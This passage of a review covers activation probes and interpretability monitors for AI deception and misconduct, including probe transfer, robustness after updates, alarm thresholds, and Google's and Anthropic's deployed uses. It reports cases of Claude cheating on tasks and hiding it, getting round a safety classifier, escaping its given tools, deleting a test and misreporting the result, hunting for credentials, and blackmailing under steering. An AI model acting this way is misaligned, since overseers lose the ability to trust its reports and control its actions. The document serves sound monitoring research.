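Another way to make probes transfer is to limit what they can learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then gave a probe only each activation's positions along these three directions, so it had far fewer confounds to pick up. They did the same for sycophancy, using flattering and critical characters.

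In tests on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these probes usually transferred better than ordinary probes. The improvement was greatest where the ordinary probes had transferred badly, but some scores fell when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The main results come from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and the results from an eight-billion-parameter model were broadly similar.

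Al Zami and colleagues tested the difference of means between deceptive and honest characters as a detector on the larger models in Liars' Bench. With the original characters, the detector had an AUROC of only 0.148 on Llama's false denials of knowledge at the layer the benchmark uses. The original deceptive characters all mislead by controlling what they disclose, and none pretends not to know something. The researchers then added ten characters, including four who deny knowledge they have. The direction computed with the added characters transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models, but failed on Qwen. On Llama, excluding the false denials, a probe trained on all the other datasets together did about as well.

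The new direction detected false denials better mainly because it responded to their wording. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the direction did no better on Llama than random directions. They then built a direction for knowledge by writing the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. When they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

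### Probes after a model update

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for each model organism, but a company that updates its model may want to keep its existing probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four targets on two models, froze them and measured their AUROC again after up to 12 kinds of update. The study covers 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, target, update, layer and training sample. Many of these cases are closely related, because there are 30 for each combination of model, target and update.

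Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely rarely harmed the probes, lowering their AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The table combines all updates and shows the results for each target.

| Target | Median AUROC before | Cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
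|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21.0% | −12 points |
| Refusal or compliance | 0.99 | 7.9% | −3 points |

Probes for personal information degraded most. In 28% of cases their AUROC ended up below 0.70, compared with about 4% for harmful requests and for high stakes. This doesn't fit the idea that abstract concepts have less stable representations, because a phone number or a home address is much more concrete than harm. But the personal-information probes were also the weakest before fine-tuning, and some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information. Duan also suggests that training easily displaces the directions that represent such fine details.

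The examples for the most stable target contrast unsafe prompts with safe ones that only look unsafe, so despite its name, it is another test for harmful requests. It was much more stable than the other harm probe, which shows how much stability can depend on the examples, even for nearly the same concept. None of the four targets was dishonesty.

The updated models mostly still represented the concepts, but along different directions. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It maps the new model's activations onto the old model's and then applies the frozen probe, much as Sadeghi and Becker did between different models. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 degraded cases, meaning that it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. A developer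 would still have to check recall at the threshold in use, because for high-stakes probes the median AUROC fell by only 0.014 while median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

### From scores to alarms

A monitor needs a threshold that works on new cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds on one group of examples and tested them on another. A monitor for high-stakes messages that combined activations with the text had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of high-stakes messages at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%, and 74% at one meant to keep them within 10%.

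The mismatch was much worse in a test of whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one of ten attempts went wrong. Other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% to 20%, although their thresholds were meant to keep the rate within 10%. These are rough estimates because the 38 cases in Gao's study were below the study's minimum of 40.

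False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a false positive rate of *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over 20. A developer who wants few interruptions per task therefore needs a much lower rate per check.

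Setting such a low threshold takes a lot of innocent examples. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent innocent cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than *α*, she needs

*(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05*

This requires 59 cases for a rate of 5% and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Even then, the guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

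Mistakes in setting thresholds can also inflate published results. A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the study's code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

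In the earlier example of the coding assistant, false alarms greatly outnumbered genuine ones because lies were rare. In general, if a share *π* of transcripts are real cases, and a detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

*πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*

Suppose that 100 transcripts in a million contain a knowing falsehood, the same rate as in the previous example. The table compares a monitor that matches the Bird Labs result with a hypothetical one that catches fewer lies but raises far fewer false alarms.

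| Recall | False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 94 | About 30,000 | 1 in 320 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | About 100 | 1 in 3 |

A small team could review the second monitor's 150 alarms by hand, but it would miss half of the lies. This trade-off matters in practice because probes already run on commercial models such as Google's Gemini. The tests on model organisms are too small to show whether a probe could match the second monitor. Each contains between 209 and 541 honest answers, so even in the largest test, a single false alarm would be a rate of almost 0.2%, nearly 20 times the rate in the table.

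A developer could instead use the first monitor and pass its alarms to a slower, more accurate checker. If the checker dismissed 99.7% of the false alarms and none of the real lies, 94 lies and about 90 false alarms would remain. But a checker that reads only the text could not confirm that a statement such as "I do not know the answer" was a lie.

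## How developers use these signals on commercial models

Google and Anthropic both read the activations of their commercial models, but for different purposes. Google runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has used features for deception, guilt and similar concepts to choose training transcripts for its staff to read, and to investigate misconduct it already knew about.

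### Probes for cyberattacks in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to screen requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is a fairly concrete topic rather than a value concept, and security experts can usually recognise such a request by reading it. The task is still hard because people defending computer systems ask similar questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

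Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of running Gemini. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

Long inputs were the main problem. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can paste in entire codebases and add a single harmful request. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

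Averaging scores across a prompt dilutes a short harmful request, as it does a short lie, and a request of 90 tokens may sit in a prompt of 900,000. Taking the highest score at any token avoids this, but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then has a 0.3% chance of crossing the threshold at least once, while one of 900,000 tokens will cross it nearly 30 times on average.

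A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches and take the highest average. Averaging ten independent scores divides their standard deviation by √10, so the same threshold is 12.6 standard deviations above the harmless average, and harmless text almost never reaches it. A harmful passage still reaches it if its scores stay high for ten tokens in a row. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works like this, but it also uses a small neural network and weights some tokens more than others.

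The table compares several ways of combining tokens against prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the requests. Gradual attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns. For disguised attacks, another Gemini model worked the harmful request into a story.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
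|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 8% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 44% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The activations contained the information needed to detect long attacks, but the probes that missed these attacks combined it badly. A detector can therefore fail almost completely even on a fairly concrete topic that the model represents well. The selected probe still missed many gradual and disguised attacks, and it flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests.

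To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. When Flash handled about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their error measure counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

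Google has since drawn on these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from prepared tests, not from that deployment. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Picking out training transcripts

Anthropic's use of internal signals is closer to monitoring value concepts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners in April, describes how researchers searched transcripts from the later stages of the model's training.

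They started with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on tasks, distress and awareness of being tested. They used pairs of contrasting examples to find sparse autoencoder features that matched these concepts, and added other features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. They then sampled training transcripts at intervals and recorded each feature's highest strength in each transcript. If that value was in the 99th percentile of a reference set, they flagged the transcript.

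Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about a concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. They filtered the rest for notable or worrying behaviour and read the most worrying clusters themselves.

Having to discard such clusters confirms that these features respond to mentions and descriptions of wrongdoing as well as to misconduct by the model. The selection rule also doesn't measure how common misconduct is, because if new transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong. Longer transcripts may be overrepresented among those flagged, for the same reason that long prompts caused false alarms in Gemini.

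The search did find behaviour that developers would want to know about. In one transcript, a feature named "strategic manipulation" was active while Claude looked through the file system for information about how its task would be graded, which it eventually found. In another, Claude gave up on the tools it had for a browser task and found a way to run commands directly on the computer, while features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active.

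A third example is harder to interpret. Claude had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it considered doing so, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented its action as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding such actions could teach it to ignore restrictions. But emptying the files was a valid solution, and the feature might also be active when Claude has permission to destroy data. Comparing this transcript with ones in which Claude was allowed to empty files would help tell these explanations apart.

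### Investigating known misconduct

Anthropic also examined transcripts of known misbehavior by early versions of the model. In one, Claude was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Claude then submitted the leaked figure, deliberately widening the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

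The change in the features is consistent with an accident followed by deliberate cheating. But Claude wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A monitor that read this reasoning could have caught the cheating without looking at any activations.

The internal evidence was more informative in a case where a safety classifier stopped Claude from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. Claude accepted the decision, then rewrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features associated with evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote, although the text didn't mention concealment.

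A different method, using an activation verbalizer, suggested that Claude regarded the workaround as legitimate. An activation verbalizer is a copy of the model trained to describe an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the description alone. This rewards descriptions that preserve information, but it doesn't directly reward true or readable ones, and verbalizers sometimes invent details.

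Anthropic concluded from the two methods together that the features tracked Claude bypassing a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. This is Chalmers's distinction between a concept and an attitude. Unlike a feature, which has only a name and a strength, a verbalizer can at least describe an attitude.

Another case resembles the coding assistant that misreports its tests. Claude had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported that the five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. The report was misleading even if the five tests did pass.

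A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active as Claude deleted the file. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, including worries about a penalty for the deletion, though Claude never mentioned grading. The verbalizer may partly have been repeating Claude's instructions, which said that most of its reward depended on the failing tests. Researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader and suspect that their dictionary was too small.

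### Features that can both promote and prevent misconduct

Steering showed that a feature associated with misconduct doesn't always make misconduct more likely. In one transcript, Claude lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the computer's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers steered against this feature, Claude searched for credentials less often and tried to finish the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly towards the feature also reduced the searching, but Claude called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

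In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature made misconduct more common, and stronger steering made it rarer again. Anthropic calls this a dual role and proposes that the feature represents both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. In this account, weak steering makes the model more likely to think of the action, while under strong steering the negative judgement leads it to refuse.

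As evidence for the negative judgement, Anthropic compared the feature with emotion directions. The ten closest were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The cosine similarities for these three were only 0.13, which is above chance but weak. The refusals also have a simpler explanation. Strong steering may make the model treat an ordinary task as dangerous and so refuse it.

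Either explanation is a problem for an automatic alarm. If the feature is strong both when Claude breaks a rule and when it refuses to, an alarm triggered by the feature's strength will flag refusals as well as violations. Steering can push a feature beyond its usual range, so researchers would need to check how strong the feature gets in ordinary refusals.

Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, which is another reason to retest an alarm after each update.

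### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are abstract, though not value concepts, and some, such as guilt and shame, involve judging one's own conduct. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, conveying the emotion without naming it or using a direct synonym. They used the same topics for every emotion, so a story's topic could not indicate which emotion it conveyed.

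For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting directions responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for pain. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, increased the signal for "terrified" in the later layers.

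In a conversation, these directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. During the user's turn, this is often the user's emotion. Signals at the token just before Claude's reply predicted the emotions in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for signals at the end of the user's message. The model represents the other speaker's emotions along a separate set of directions, almost at right angles to those for the current speaker. It uses the same directions for two fictional characters, so neither set is specific to Claude.

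The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that a character might have without expressing it. They trained a probe for this, and it did well on conversations like its training examples, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly and mostly to text with no clear emotional content. They found no good evidence of such a state, though a model could still retrieve a character's emotion from earlier text when needed. A monitor would therefore have to read the right tokens and identify the speaker.

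Steering with the directions had large effects on misconduct. In one scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it must write code that passes a set of tests, including one that requires an unrealistic speed. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated on the tests when researchers added or subtracted a direction scaled to 5% of an activation's usual length.

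| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The two directions had opposite effects when added to the model, so a general disturbance can't easily explain these results. The steered model also cheated without showing desperation in its text, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the emotional signal. The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

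Steering shows that a direction can cause misconduct, but a monitor works only if the signal also predicts misconduct without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with six versions of the blackmail scenario and 50 replies to each. Versions with a stronger signal for "desperate" tended to produce more blackmail, but six versions are too few to estimate how reliable a monitor would be.

The same emotion can also have different effects on different kinds of misconduct. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards calm reduced blackmail but made it more sycophantic. In Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because the model deliberated less. Steering towards frustration reduced these actions. A monitor that flags low calm might therefore catch blackmail but miss destructive actions.

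Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the directions as real-time monitors, but they don't report doing so. They searched training transcripts for strong emotional signals, and most of those they found came from role-play or from emotional text the model was reading.

### What changed in later models

Anthropic used interpretability before Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes sparse autoencoder features and related methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The search of Mythos Preview's training transcripts was the company's first use of its feature pipeline at that scale.

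By November, Anthropic was also using internal signals to score test transcripts. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two versions released that month share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the system card for Mythos 5.2 measures whether the model thinks it is being tested. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings from those tools link awareness of the test to a specific choice by the model.

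Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Unlike the 99th-percentile rule, this method can show changes in frequency, because it scores every transcript on a fixed scale. But the results depend on the judge correctly identifying which internal states influenced which choices.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. Anthropic had tested this in an early version of Mythos Preview by steering against such awareness. Misconduct rose modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Steering with unrelated directions had smaller effects or none that the researchers could detect. An intervention like this is better evidence of influence than a judge's reading of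 a transcript.

Anthropic's earlier measurements also show how much the choice of method matters. In April, a difference-of-means probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. In automated tests, the verbalizer and the model's own text together revealed awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns. The verbalizer found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff. The 7.6% is a share of turns, so it can't be compared directly with the 43%, which is a share of transcripts.

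### Triage and alarms

Anthropic's pipeline triages training transcripts by selecting which ones people should look at. An alarm, such as Google's probes, has to classify each new case, often before a person checks it. A signal can be useful for triage even if it would work very poorly as an alarm.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct, and a feature flags 1,000 transcripts, including 30 of those 100. A researcher who reads the flagged transcripts would find serious misconduct in 3% of them, 30 times the rate in a random sample. That is a great help in looking for problems. But if the feature were used as an alarm, 97% of its alerts would be false, and it would miss 70 of the 100 serious cases.

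The published examples aren't enough to determine which numbers apply to a real feature. They are genuine cases, but Anthropic chose them from a larger set, and its staff had already selected the transcripts partly by using these signals. Finding the missed cases would require reading transcripts that the signals did not flag, and in this example a random sample of 3,000 of those would contain only about two serious cases.

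Anthropic trains the models, builds the interpretability tools, has Claude sort the results and decides what to publish, so a mistaken interpretation could go unnoticed through several stages of checking. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis to test Anthropic's conclusions about Claude because they don't have access to the model's activations. They can test the method on open models, using the training code and trained verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released.

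To test these signals fairly as alarms, developers would need to choose transcripts without using the signals and have reviewers judge the model's conduct without seeing the readings. They would also have to set the threshold in advance and publish both recall and the false positive rate. Google did much of this for cyberattacks, which are easier to label than a model's own deception.
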